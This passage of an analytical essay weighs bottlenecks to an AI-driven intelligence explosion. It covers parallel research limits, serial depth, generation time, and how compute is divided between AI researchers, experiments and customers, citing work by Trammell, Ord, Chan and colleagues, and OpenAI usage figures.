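Trammell raises a different problem, which would remain even if compute were plentiful. Twice as many factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can split the work into different tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that researchers can do this without limit.

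Trammell gives two limits on what parallel experiments can achieve. The first is serial depth. More chips can run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. The second is that a company can't try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be $2^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible models.

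The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results, and spread out over the promising directions. The tools available at any time limit how many can work together usefully, and improving those tools is itself research. If the tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

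Trammell concedes that AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs, so switching from people to AI could greatly raise the limit on coordination. Copies of one model now tend to have the same biases, but developers may learn to make them more varied. Trammell therefore treats the limit as unmeasured and doesn't predict that it will prevent an explosion.

Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model efficiently, and finding the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work. Gao and colleagues' tests of AutoScientists come close to this, and their largest team, with 14 agents, never scored best. AIRA2 gained nothing measurable from its last four GPUs. These limits are very low compared with a million researchers, but they apply to particular systems on narrow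 tasks. Answering Trammell's question of how fast better tools would raise these limits requires repeating the test as the tools improve.

The best answer to the point about serial depth is that researchers can reduce it in ways other than adding chips. A small test takes a day and a half and a frontier run takes months, so a research program that relies on small tests can complete many more rounds in a year. Choosing experiments better also reduces the number of rounds needed. Both approaches depend on small results holding at large scale, which Davidson and the skeptics disagree about.

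In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the length of one round, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Ord shows mathematically that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress can still be extremely fast, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

To reach Davidson's threshold of a 100,000-fold improvement in a year, software has to become about 18 times as efficient per generation if each generation takes three months, or 2.6 times if each takes one month. Researchers could also improve their algorithms several times between full training runs, so some of the progress could have a generation time shorter than the interval between those runs.

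Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Davidson and other researchers from several leading AI companies and universities, wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They cite estimates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck appears. They call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs, but nobody knows whether they do. They found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Companies could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but it is unclear how much improvement that allows.

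### Researchers and experiments share the same chips

AI researchers need chips to run, and those chips cannot run experiments at the same time, so automating research leaves less of the compute budget for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs.

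How much compute experiments lose when researchers are added depends on how the chips are already divided. If researchers use 10 percent of the chips and experiments use the rest, doubling the number of researchers reduces the compute for experiments by 11 percent. If researchers already use 40 percent, doubling their number reduces it by two thirds.

In small projects, such as SkyPilot's run with 16 GPUs, the AI researcher can account for only a few percent of the cost. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that once the leading company has automated much of its research, it will devote 5 to 10 percent of its compute to running AI researchers, 35 percent to their experiments and 20 percent to generating training data. No company has published figures to compare with this forecast.

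Coding-agent use is rising quickly at OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, close to the cost of one of Hugging Face's small tests. The top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. These figures use customer prices, so the chips themselves probably cost less. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* reports growth that can't continue for long, since six more doublings would bring the median to over $38,000 a day.

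OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026. The company links this to its coding agents but notes that its compute also grew, and it expects compute to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. Experiments were probably already waiting for chips that month. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of GPUs training Astra-class models fell by 59 percent over the following week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

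Experiments compete with users for chips. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described a choice between using scarce compute for a company's own research and selling access to its models. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research work worth $1 million in salaries, which would be a reason to keep the best models inside the company. But researchers in ten interviews also pointed out that AI companies have to satisfy investors and bring in revenue, much of which pays for chips.
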